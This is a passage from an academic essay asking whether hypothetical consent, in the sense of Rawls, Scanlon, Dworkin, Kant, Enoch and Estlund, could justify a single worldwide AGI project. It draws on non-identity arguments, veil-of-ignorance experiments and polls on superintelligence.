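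The global veil is the better test when the concern is extinction. Rawls wants to protect societies that reject liberal institutions, but people in those societies want to survive as much as anyone else, and counting their lives equally imposes nothing on them. The case for the global veil is weaker on the question of who should govern AGI, because societies disagree about what good government is.

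The two veils also differ on whether the parties can consider a worldwide project. Rawls's representatives aim to protect their peoples' independence, so they would be unlikely to give it up. Behind the global veil, people do not know their nationality and can ask, as Rawls put it, "whether, and in what form, there should be states, or peoples, at all". Pogge's *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* lists Scanlon among the philosophers who have considered starting from the global veil. An advocate of one worldwide project therefore has more reason to favour the global veil than Rawls's version, though neither gives much support to a national project.

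### Counting the people a project represents

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that Forethought describes as work in progress, approaches the question of whose agreement to imagine by counting people. It considers what should follow if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. The project's board would decide what values to give its systems. If those systems quickly became superintelligent, the board could disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a rival. The note tentatively suggests that a coalition of democracies should run such a project, and that it need not include every country.

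One of the note's reasons is that moving from a single ruler to a project that represents a hundred million people gains eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion gains only one. So most of the improvement comes from avoiding autocracy, and including everybody adds little.

The figures for the two steps are slightly inconsistent. Eight billion is 80 times a hundred million, which is nearly two orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is right for a coalition of about 800 million, but then the step from a single ruler to the coalition is almost nine. Either way, the first step is much larger on this scale, so the error does not affect the argument.

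Forethought offers the figures as a measure of moral diversity, meaning the range of moral views that would influence the future, but they would be a poor measure of legitimacy. An aristocracy of 10,000 people is four orders of magnitude above a single ruler, so on this scale it would be halfway to a democracy of a hundred million. A country that let only one adult in ten vote would be just one order of magnitude short of universal suffrage, though nobody would call that a minor defect. If we instead count the people left out, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people reduces the number without a voice by just over 1%, from about 8 billion to 7.9 billion. Nearly all of the improvement comes from including the rest.

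It is hard to see why legitimacy should follow a logarithm. A project claims a right to impose its decisions on each person, and if a Nigerian has no say in it, their objection is no weaker because a hundred million other people do.

The count is doubtful even as a measure of diversity, because it matters which people a project adds. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. Forethought treats this as a reason for caution about a worldwide democracy. But the gap also suggests that people outside the coalition think differently from those inside it, so including them would add more diversity than the number of zeros implies.

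Two other arguments in the note are stronger. The United States would have to give up a lot of power to a worldwide democracy, and pressing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. Several governments with real control over a project could also resist any one of them that turned authoritarian, which protects people outside the coalition as well as inside it. Neither argument shows that outsiders have consented, but people can hypothetically consent to a project without helping to run it. People behind a global veil might choose a project run by democracies if they expected a worldwide vote to fail or to put a strongman in charge. They would then want guarantees in case they turned out to be outsiders, and Forethought recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible assurances that it will not later violate their sovereignty.

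### People who have not been born

Forethought also observes that neither kind of project would represent most of the beings who matter, since most of them are future beings. Including them in an imagined agreement runs into the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had met a month later, they would probably have had a different child. A merger of the AI companies would move engineers to new cities and change the daily lives of millions of other people, so it would change who met whom and when they had children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the merger. Suppose a woman born in 2200 has a hard life that is still worth living, and traces her hardship to the merger. Without the merger she would never have existed, so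 it is difficult to say that the merger harmed her.

Extinction is the extreme case, because no one else would ever be born. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why it might be wrong: it would keep future people from existing, end civilisation and rational life, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons, because a person who never exists cannot object, and the end of civilisation is a loss to the world rather than to a particular person.

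Frick has also argued that preventing people from being born is not what makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to both that nothing in these theories rules out an "existential" claim, meaning a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, every possible person could object to a race that might kill us all. But then every possible child could also object to a couple's decision not to have children. One could answer that the couple's own reasons easily outweigh such a claim, but a claim so easily outweighed would add little to the case against extinction.

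Rethink Priorities reaches a similar result without denying that future people matter. Any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, so her claim has almost no weight if we discount it by that chance.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that future people's complaints are weak even if they can complain just as we can and their number does not depend on what we do. These assumptions set aside non-identity and extinction's effect on births. In her example, a hundred million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease that a cheap pill would prevent, and Arthur is already dying of it. There is money for the pills or for Arthur's treatment, but not for both. If the risks are independent, the pills would save about 5,000 people. But if everybody shares one fate, as they would if an AI system went rogue, most likely nobody will die, and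 each person's complaint is only 0.005% as strong as Arthur's. Curran thinks that most attempts to help the distant future are like the pills, since we can barely affect the odds for people who will live thousands of years from now. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she argues that longtermism conflicts more generally with doubts about adding up people's claims.

She admits that this reasoning looks absurd in other cases. It seems to imply that a government should treat one dying man before it protects a city of ten million from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting. She answers that we know how to protect cities, with evacuation plans for instance, and that some city will need them sooner or later, whereas we do not know how to steer the far future.

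Whether her argument applies to a single project therefore depends on how well the project would work. In the invented figures used for the veil, the project lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, 2,000 times the risk that the pills remove, so the complaint is not negligible. But if merging the companies would improve safety only a little, as Forethought thinks, future people's claim to the merger is as weak as the claim of the people who want the pills.

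### Putting possible people behind the veil

Rawls places people of a single generation behind the veil without telling them which one, so they already know that they exist. They can agree on how much each generation should save for the next, but they cannot decide whether there will be a next one. A veil that also hid whether they are alive yet might do better than Scanlon's test.

Suppose instead that the veil covers every possible person, and that there are two possible futures. In one, the eight billion people alive now have lives worth 10, nobody has children, and humanity dies out peacefully. In the other, humanity continues and another 92 billion people have lives worth 8. The average over the people who actually live is 10 in the first future and 8.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's chooser would prefer extinction. If she might also turn out to be one of the people who never exist, and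 that counts as 0, extinction averages only 0.8 and she prefers the longer future.

That seems more sensible, but if there are a trillion possible people, she would prefer a trillion lives worth 1 each, barely worth living, to a hundred billion lives averaging 8.16. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Assigning zero to nonexistence is also questionable, because a person who never exists has no life to value, so whoever sets up the veil has to choose the number.

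### Does the complaint against autocracy survive?

Leaving out people who never exist weakens the argument for a single project. The project is meant to reduce the risk of extinction, which then counts for less because only the living lose by it. But it also increases the risk of a permanent autocracy, which still counts in full because the people born under it will exist and can complain.

The effect can be large. Take the earlier figures again, with 10 percentage points less risk of death, 20 more of autocracy, and t as the value of life under the autocracy. Suppose that 92 billion more people will be born if humanity survives, whether in freedom or not. If we add up everyone's expected losses, the single project is better when

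0.10 × (people who lose by extinction) > 0.20 × (people who lose by autocracy) × (1 − t)

| Whose losses count | Lose by extinction | Lose by autocracy | Single project wins if t is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.50 |
| People alive now and anyone later born | 8 billion | 100 billion | 0.96 |
| Everyone who might be born | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.50 |

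If we count only people who are born at some point, a single project is acceptable only if life under the autocracy is almost as good as a free life. Counting only existing people, as Nick Bostrom does in a 2026 paper on superintelligence, would keep the threshold at 0.50. Counting every possible person would also keep it there, although much more would then be at stake on both sides.

The sum adds up different people's losses, which Scanlon does not allow. If we compare complaints one at a time, the threshold stays at about 0.50 in every case, because the complaint of a person born under the autocracy is hardly stronger than that of someone who lives through its founding. The uneven effect is therefore a problem mainly for people who add up losses but count unborn people only if they are eventually born.

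The non-identity problem may remove even that. The people born under the autocracy would owe their existence to the project that created it. If their lives are worth living, the project did not make them worse off, and they seem to have no more of a complaint than the woman in 2200. Then only people alive now would count on either side.

This goes too far. A child whose enslaved parents met because their owner brought them to the same plantation would not exist without slavery, yet her owner clearly wrongs her, because he could free her today and does not. The rulers of a permanent autocracy would wrong each new generation in the same way. Non-identity is a better defence for the founders, because they can say that nobody born later would otherwise have lived. But Scanlon's test applies to positions, and anyone born under the autocracy would be in the position of a subject who can neither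 leave nor remove her rulers. Whoever she turns out to be, she can object to a principle that lets people create that position, and nobody is in the position of never having existed. If that is right, she still has a complaint against the founders, and the possible people still have none. A founder who intends to make a regime permanent also has less excuse than one who leaves later generations able to change it.

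### Digital minds

A digital mind would be a computer system with experiences or interests of its own. Nobody knows whether any AI system is one or could become one, but if digital minds count, they affect both tests. Under Scanlon's test, a system that wanted to stop working could object to its treatment, and a single project would be its only possible employer. Behind a veil, a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone would have a 99% chance of being a copy if the project had copied one contented system a trillion times. Whoever controlled the copying could therefore make almost any arrangement look like one that people would choose. Forethought sees the same danger in real voting and would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, so that no country could gain control by multiplying its digital citizens. That would protect people from being outvoted, but it would give digital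 minds no say, no matter how many there were or how badly the project treated them.

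## What people choose when they are asked

Researchers can test the premise that people would agree to a single AGI project by studying what real people choose, though they have less control over who takes part and what participants know than the designer of a thought experiment does. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that imitate the veil of ignorance and from opinion polls about superintelligence, but neither has included exactly that choice.

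### Experiments with the veil

In 1987 Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published experiments in which groups of five university students chose among four rules for dividing income. They could maximize the lowest income, which is close to Rawls's difference principle, or maximize the average, which is close to Harsanyi's view. They could also maximize the average while either guaranteeing everyone a minimum or limiting the gap between richest and poorest. Each group had to agree unanimously before anyone knew which income they would get, and the experimenters paid them according to the result. Most groups chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income.

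The students only had to agree on a sum of money, but to apply their rule to AGI, we first need to say what the minimum is. Neither competing projects nor a single project can guarantee a minimum, so a chooser can only limit the chance of falling below it. With the invented figures used earlier for the veil, the single project is safer if the minimum is being alive (a 10% risk, against 20% with competition), and competition is safer if the minimum is being alive and free (a 30% risk, against 40% with a single project).

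In a 2019 *PNAS* paper, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested the veil of ignorance on life-and-death dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One experiment used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first said what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. They were then more likely than other participants to approve of the push. The researchers found similar shifts in a hospital dilemma, in real donations to charity and in views on how self-driving cars should behave.

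*Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), by Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, summarises the third piece of research, which is about AI itself. They and their colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 online participants in the United Kingdom. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise a group's total or help its worst-off members, when some members started with an advantage. People who did not know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. They were also more likely to keep their choice when they later learned their position and could change their minds. This matters for hypothetical consent because an agreement that people still accept once they know their position is much closer to an agreement between real people.

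The three studies seem to support three different rules, but their participants chose from different options. Weidinger's participants could not choose a high total with a guaranteed minimum, so anyone who wanted that combination had to settle for the rule that favoured the worst-off. On the footbridge, somebody dies either way. The worst position is therefore equally bad, and concern for the worst-off gives no reason to prefer either option, but the number of deaths does. Extinction resembles the footbridge in this respect, while subjection to a ruling group is more like Weidinger's game, in which some people start ahead of others.

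None of the studies produced general agreement on what to do. Imagining the veil made some answers more common, but participants who had done the same exercise still disagreed. Frohlich's groups did agree unanimously, but each had only five members, who could talk face to face and were dividing small sums.

### From small stakes to survival

A student who ends up with the lowest income in an experiment only goes home with less money, so it is hard to infer from her choices what she would accept if she might die or spend her life under a dictator. In 2002, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in gambling experiments that people became more cautious when real payoffs were twenty or more times larger. If that pattern continues, people choosing between AGI policies would give more weight to the worst outcomes than any laboratory group does. But they could be more cautious and still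 not know whether to fear death or autocracy more.

The experimenters also told people exactly what would happen. Frohlich's students could see the incomes each rule would produce, and people given the footbridge case knew who would live or die under each choice. Someone choosing how to build AGI has only disputed estimates of the outcomes. By design, the experiments remove disagreement about such estimates, which was the main obstacle to agreement behind the veil.

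Weidinger's team found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their participants' choices, and that people behind the veil more often gave fairness as their reason. This is a problem for deriving the terms of an agreement from Harsanyi's or Buchak's formula, since both treat the choice as a gamble. Fairness also gives people a stronger reason to object to a small group ruling everyone else than to extinction, which would treat everybody alike. To learn what people would choose when survival and tyranny are at issue, researchers would have to ask them directly, and the answers would be hypothetical because nobody can put real lives at stake in an experiment.

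The experiments support the conclusion that people can reason from behind a veil of ignorance, and that doing so makes their choices more impartial. The results give no reason to expect that everyone would make the same choice about AGI.

### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Most of the polls are American, and organisations that campaign on AI paid for some of the most detailed ones. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", as well as a statement that many researchers think superhuman AI could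 follow within months or weeks of expert-level AI, which may have alarmed some respondents.

Of those adults, 64% were against developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business or as fast as possible. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release by Hardin (2026), quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% included undecided people and the roughly 11% of adults who were content with normal business development.

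More recent polls point the same way, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The two polls are compatible, because a voter can want proof of control first without opposing superintelligence itself.

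Polls about AI in general find more support for continuing development. In a September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The September poll that Townhall cited, in which a majority wanted an immediate halt, was about superintelligence, and many people seem to want better AI but not superintelligence.

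A defender of hypothetical consent can answer that the respondents don't know enough. Many don't. Public First, a research firm, found that 44% of Americans were unaware that leading laboratories aim to build superintelligence, and that 23% thought trying to build it was a good idea. But if ignorance explained the opposition, people who know more should be less opposed. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do, and found the reverse:

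| View of superhuman AI | Low score | Moderate score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against developing it under current conditions | 49% | 64% | 72% |
| Extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 48% | 65% | 79% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to develop it | 48% | 65% | 75% |
| In favour of continued development | 23% | 15% | 13% |

The high scorers were also older and better educated than average, so something other than their knowledge may have made them cautious. People who work in the technology industry, or who described their own knowledge as advanced, were more open to unrestricted development. Still, a defender who claims that better-informed people would come to agree has to explain why the high scorers in the table were cautious.

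The poll also bears on whether people fear death more than subjection. Overall, 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 65% thought the same of concentrated power. The gap is wider when people describe their own worries. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which 74% were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% that it could end the human race. These figures don't show that people would rather die than live under a dictator, since some may think extinction unlikely, and power in the hands of companies is a milder prospect than a permanent autocracy.

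### Who should run it?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), three researchers at the American think tank RAND, asked the survey question closest to the choice of a single project. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, they surveyed 2,000 American adults on RAND's own panel in March and April 2025 and asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as these become more capable. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

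The most common answer was "none of the above". Of the people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The researchers took "none of the above" to mean no opinion, but it could equally mean that a respondent trusted nobody on the list. The difference matters for an argument about consent because, on the second reading, the largest group of respondents rejected every operator on offer. Respondents were also asked whom they would trust most, and someone can trust one body more than the others without wanting it to have a monopoly.

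Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll gave a similar answer about who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second and technology companies fourth. But people who want scientists to make those decisions may not want them to own the only laboratory developing it.

Support for an international body shrinks when a question mentions the trade-offs. *AI Governance*, from the AI policy organisation Fathom, reports that 83% of Americans supported slowing AGI development until the risks are better understood. Opinion split almost evenly when Fathom asked about managing the slowdown through international coordination, and support dropped further when it added that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions. Research by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies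 Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, found majorities in favour of multilateral cooperation in developing AI, but the same respondents also favoured American advancement. Under a single worldwide project, they would have to choose between the two.

The best evidence from outside the United States is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether authority was national or international. Putting safety rather than innovation first raised the chance that people would choose a regulation by an estimated 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other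 features.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international authority, Chinese respondents preferred national authority, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for sharing control was therefore weakest in the two countries most able to build AGI alone, as one would expect if people choose with their own position in mind. The veil is supposed to remove that influence. The experiment asked who should regulate AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results can't show that the other five publics would accept an international monopoly on AGI development.

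Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries on rule by a strong leader or the military. The comparison between the whole group and the likely members of a project is provisional evidence at best, because an overall figure can change a lot depending on whether countries are weighted equally or by population. Approving of strong leaders in general is also different from accepting one who can never be removed. A respondent may have in mind a leader she admires, but behind the veil she could not count on getting that leader.

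### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group that included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

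The second condition requires actual support, so an argument about what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance could not satisfy it. The condition also applies to every developer, so even a single project that had absorbed all its rivals and solved the technical problems would need the public's approval before building superintelligence. The text does not define strong buy-in, which could mean a bare majority of Americans or a majority in every country, and the latter would be far harder to achieve.

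The number of signatories is uncertain. One count on the statement's website was 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's version of the petition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a figure of over 133,000, which is probably more recent. Even the higher figure is about one person in 60,000, and signatories are self-selected, so the count is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said at the launch that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", and that his organisation had asked, though it had asked only 2,000 Americans.

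### Polls and hypothetical choices

Polls bear most directly on the claim that people today, with their present beliefs, would agree to build superintelligence soon. The American polls count heavily against that claim. They count less against the claim that people would accept a single project as a lesser evil, because most of the polls didn't offer that choice.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a country is divided over three options:

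| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Pause | Single project | Regulated competition |
| 35% | Regulated competition | Pause | Single project |
| 25% | Single project | Pause | Regulated competition |

If a pollster asks people to choose between a single project and competition, 65% will choose the single project. If the choice is between a single project and a pause, 75% will reject the single project. Both polls are accurate, so a defender of the single project who reports only the first can truthfully say that most people would agree to it. Asking about each policy separately doesn't solve the problem, because people can support more than one. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe, so at least 37%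 supported both.

If the argument depends on what calm, informed and impartial people would choose, ordinary polls can't refute it, since its defenders can always say that the respondents were ill-informed or self-interested. Deliberative polls would be a better test. In these, researchers question a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings and time to discuss the subject with experts and one another, and then question them again. If most participants supported a single project after hearing the best objections, that would be evidence for the first premise. If they didn't, defenders would need a better reply than that the participants hadn't deliberated enough. But even in a well-run deliberative poll, participants still know their own nationality, so they may not be impartial.

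Polls can also supply facts that the thought experiments need. The calculations behind the veil depended on how bad people think permanent autocracy would be, and a pollster could ask how much extra risk of it they would accept to make extinction less likely. The answers would be better than a philosopher's guess about what everybody wants, though still rough, because few people have thought about such trade-offs and small changes in the wording of the question would probably change the results.

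Scanlon's test depends more on what people's objections are than on how many people object, so the most useful responses for applying it may be those of people who chose "none of the above". A researcher could ask them why. They might have strong complaints about unchecked power or a general dislike of surveys, and which it is can't be told from the percentages alone.

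## Whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone

Even if the polls had gone the other way, and everyone would agree to a single AGI project if asked under ideal conditions, a defender would still have to explain why this hypothetical agreement matters, because nobody has actually agreed to one.

### No contract at all

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls, denies that a hypothetical agreement binds people the way an actual contract does. If people sign a contract, their signatures are a reason to hold them to it, separate from the reasons they had for signing, so someone who misjudged his own interest usually still has to keep the bargain. A hypothetical contract provides no such separate reason, and Dworkin concludes that "it is no contract at all."

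One of Dworkin's examples is a painting. On Monday the owner doesn't know its value and would sell it to you for $100, but you don't ask. On Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. On Wednesday you can't have a court make him sell it for $100 on the ground that he would have accepted on Monday, even though he was just lucky that you didn't ask.

The same could happen to an AI company. Suppose one believes in March that it is falling behind and would gladly merge into a single project for a small share of the proceeds. In June it discovers a much safer way to train its models and wants to stay independent. If it had signed in March, the project could hold it to the deal. Since nobody offered it that deal in March, the project can't take it over on those terms.

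Dworkin uses a poker game to explain why appeals to what people would have agreed to can still sound convincing. Two players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player says that the second would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed the possibility before the game. That is probably true, but the real argument is that throwing the hand in is fair, and that only someone with a winning hand would object. If the second player could show that it was unfair, the claim that he would have agreed would leave him nothing more to answer.

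It also matters why someone would have agreed. If the second player would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play and the first insisted on it, the fact that he would have agreed is no argument for the rule. Many small countries would probably accept almost any terms from an AGI project if they would otherwise have to go without its medicines. Their agreement would reflect their weakness and would not be evidence that the terms were fair.

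Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest in reply to the suggestion that the agreement matters because it shows the project is in everyone's interest. A bet at good odds is in your antecedent interest even if the horse loses, but it is in your actual interest only if the horse wins. The veil of ignorance concerns antecedent interest, which changes as people learn more. If you hold a ticket on a longshot, you might do well to sell it before the race for twice what you paid, but that would not entitle me to take it from you for that sum when the horse is about to win.

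A defender can answer that the veil hides only what people should not use anyway, such as a founder's knowledge that his laboratory is ahead. Dworkin thinks this answer fails. If an arrangement that favours the founder is obviously unfair, we can reject it for that reason without the veil. If it isn't obviously unfair, hiding his position changes what is in his interest, so his choice behind the veil is no evidence of his actual interests.

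In the AGI case, the veil of ignorance also hides knowledge that people may fairly use, such as a journalist's knowledge that the government running the project has imprisoned her colleagues.

### Kant's test for laws

Kant had already given up the idea that the original contract binds people because somebody made it. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he called the contract an idea of reason that lawmakers should use to test their laws. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. His example is a law that makes one class the hereditary rulers of the rest. He also argues that a war tax is unjust if it falls on some landowners and spares others of the same rank, but that it passes the test if it falls on everyone in proportion, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary.

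The argument doesn't depend on a promise, so the painting is not a counterexample. The test also immediately rules out some AGI projects, such as one whose founders could leave control of it to their children, because that would create a hereditary ruling class, and one that put everyone at risk but kept the benefits for its owners, because that would resemble the lopsided tax.

But the test is easy to pass, because Kant asks whether a people *could* agree. He adds that a law may be just even if the people would refuse it when asked. A people could agree to a single project with safeguards, to the law that Amodei proposes, or to a pause, so the test gives a defender no reason to prefer the single project.

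Kant based the duty to obey the law on a duty to live under common laws, not on a hypothetical agreement. He thought people may force their neighbours to join them under such laws, but that states may not force one another, because they already have laws of their own. A country that wanted to force others into a worldwide project therefore could not cite him in support.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the modern version of this reply in a 1987 essay on the foundations of liberalism. When we ask what people would accept instead of what they do accept, he writes, "we shift our emphasis away from the will" and look at their reasons for accepting it. On this reading, the claim that people would agree to a single project means that they have good reasons to agree. That is a sensible claim, but a person can have excellent reasons to do something without anyone else having the right to make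 her do it. For example, a man with a bad tooth has good reason to see a dentist, but his neighbours may not force him to go.

### Reasons without a right to enforce

Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, agrees with Dworkin about enforcement but still defends hypothetical consent. If she promises a man $25 to weed her garden and then doesn't pay, he may make her pay. If he weeds it without asking and demands $25 on the grounds that she would have agreed, he may not make her pay, even if she would have.

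Stark thinks Dworkin's objection does not apply to theories of morality such as Scanlon's. Hitting people is wrong whether or not you ever promised not to, so the fact that nobody agreed to a moral principle is no criticism of it. If a principle passes Scanlon's test, people have reason to follow it of their own accord. Theories of government also have to say what a state may force people to do, and Stark criticises the philosopher Thomas Nagel for adapting Scanlon's test, which is about unforced agreement, to justify force.

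Scanlon's test can permit some force, so her view is too strict. If she were right, the test could show that rival laboratories have good reason to close, but not that anybody may close them. But people may use force in self-defence whether or not the attacker ever agreed to it, and a principle that allows this is a moral principle like any other. In self-defence, though, the danger the attacker poses justifies the force, which may go no further than that danger requires.

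Stark separates whether a political principle is justified from whether a particular person has to obey it, and thinks hypothetical consent can answer only the first question. (She calls a justified principle "legitimate", a weaker sense of the word than the right to rule.) Even if Canada's government is entirely justified, an American has no duty to serve in its army. She points out that Rawls relied on a natural duty to support just institutions that "exist and apply to us", and never claimed that citizens must obey because people would have agreed behind the veil of ignorance.

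A single project does not exist yet, so this duty cannot require anyone to obey it. Rawls also thinks people should help to set up just institutions, but only when this doesn't require too much sacrifice, and a company that had to dissolve itself would object that it does. An appeal to fairness might be stronger. If most developers have slowed down for everyone's safety, one that keeps racing benefits from their restraint without contributing any, which is a good reason to think it is acting badly. But it could contribute by slowing down too, without handing its work to a monopoly.

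In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes more sharply between a state's justification and its legitimacy. Justifying a state means showing that having it is better than having none, while its legitimacy is its right to rule particular people, which depends on its dealings with each of them. He compares the state to a business, which may be useful, honest and well run without having any right to your custom. Simmons thinks that only actual consent can give a state the right to rule someone, and he accepts that hardly any existing state has it.

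A defender of a single project can object that it is unfair to hold the project to a standard that every alternative fails. If no government has the right to rule, then a government that only regulates AI companies lacks it too, as does one that lets them race. The objection is reasonable, but the project still differs from existing governments, which already hold their power and in many cases answer to voters. A project that wants new and possibly irreversible power should have to meet a higher standard than an institution people can reform.

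Simmons's distinction also limits what the arguments from the veil can show. If a single project would halve the risk of extinction, that would do much to justify it in his sense, but it would not give the project a right over a laboratory in Bangalore, any more than an excellent airline has a right to make people fly with it.

### Arrangements people can accept as their own

David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, suggests first asking why actual consent matters, and then whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. If you are thirsty, water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help you, but sometimes a hypothetical version is good enough. He thinks consent protects two things that people often confuse.

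One is what he calls non-alienation. People have deep commitments that they endorse and that make them who they are, and treating them in ways that go against these commitments is a kind of assault. Hypothetical consent can help protect people from this. For example, doctors can respect an unconscious patient's commitments by considering what she would have agreed to.

The other is sovereignty, meaning that some decisions are yours to make. Enoch imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He understands the risk and asks again. His deepest commitments don't involve salt, so her refusal does not alienate him from them. But it is his dinner and his body, and she should give him the salt. Whether he would have decided differently under other conditions is irrelevant, because he has actually decided.

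He thinks politics is largely about sovereignty, or who gets to decide. A dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deepest commitments, he writes, is "still very much a dictatorship". He therefore considers hypothetical consent hopeless as a basis for political authority, though he allows that fitting what people care about counts in an arrangement's favour.

A single project could do well by the first standard. It might let religious communities refuse its technology, keep its systems from undermining people's beliefs, and leave languages and customs alone. People would have less to complain about under such a project than under one that changed their beliefs and ways of life. But if they had no say in the project, they would have no control over how it treated them, even if it treated them exactly as they wished.

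A defender might point out that nobody has sovereignty over AGI now, since a few companies are deciding for everyone. That objection applies equally to the race and to a single project. It is a reason to give people a say through votes, treaties or representatives with real powers, and an imagined agreement does not give them one.

Enoch's kind of hypothetical consent depends on the commitments of actual people. The veil of ignorance hides those commitments, so a choice made behind it doesn't show whether a real Catholic or a real anarchist would feel alienated from the project. To find that out, a defender would have to learn what people believe and imagine them better informed but otherwise the same. The resulting agreement would be less uniform than agreement behind the veil, because real people disagree.

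### When refusing would be wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), David Estlund tries to derive a duty to obey from consent that nobody gave. Most people think that consent counts only if it meets certain standards, so an agreement made at gunpoint is void. But they also think that a refusal always counts, however bad the reasons for it. Estlund asks why a refusal can't be void as well.

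In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses. If nobody is under another person's authority without consenting to it, then Joe has escaped her authority by behaving despicably. Estlund finds that hard to believe. He thinks Joe had a duty to agree, that his refusal is therefore void, and that he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent.

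He uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require someone to act by telling them to. The flight attendant's instructions are more than good advice. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water first, he should still fetch the bandages, unless the mistake is grave.

Consider a founder in Joe's position. Suppose the danger from competing laboratories is as great as some researchers fear, and governments ask him to put his company under a common authority, but he refuses because he wants to be first. His refusal might well be wrong, and if it is, under normative consent he is bound as if he had agreed. This result is stronger than any that a theory based on the veil of ignorance can offer, because it gives the actual founder a duty.

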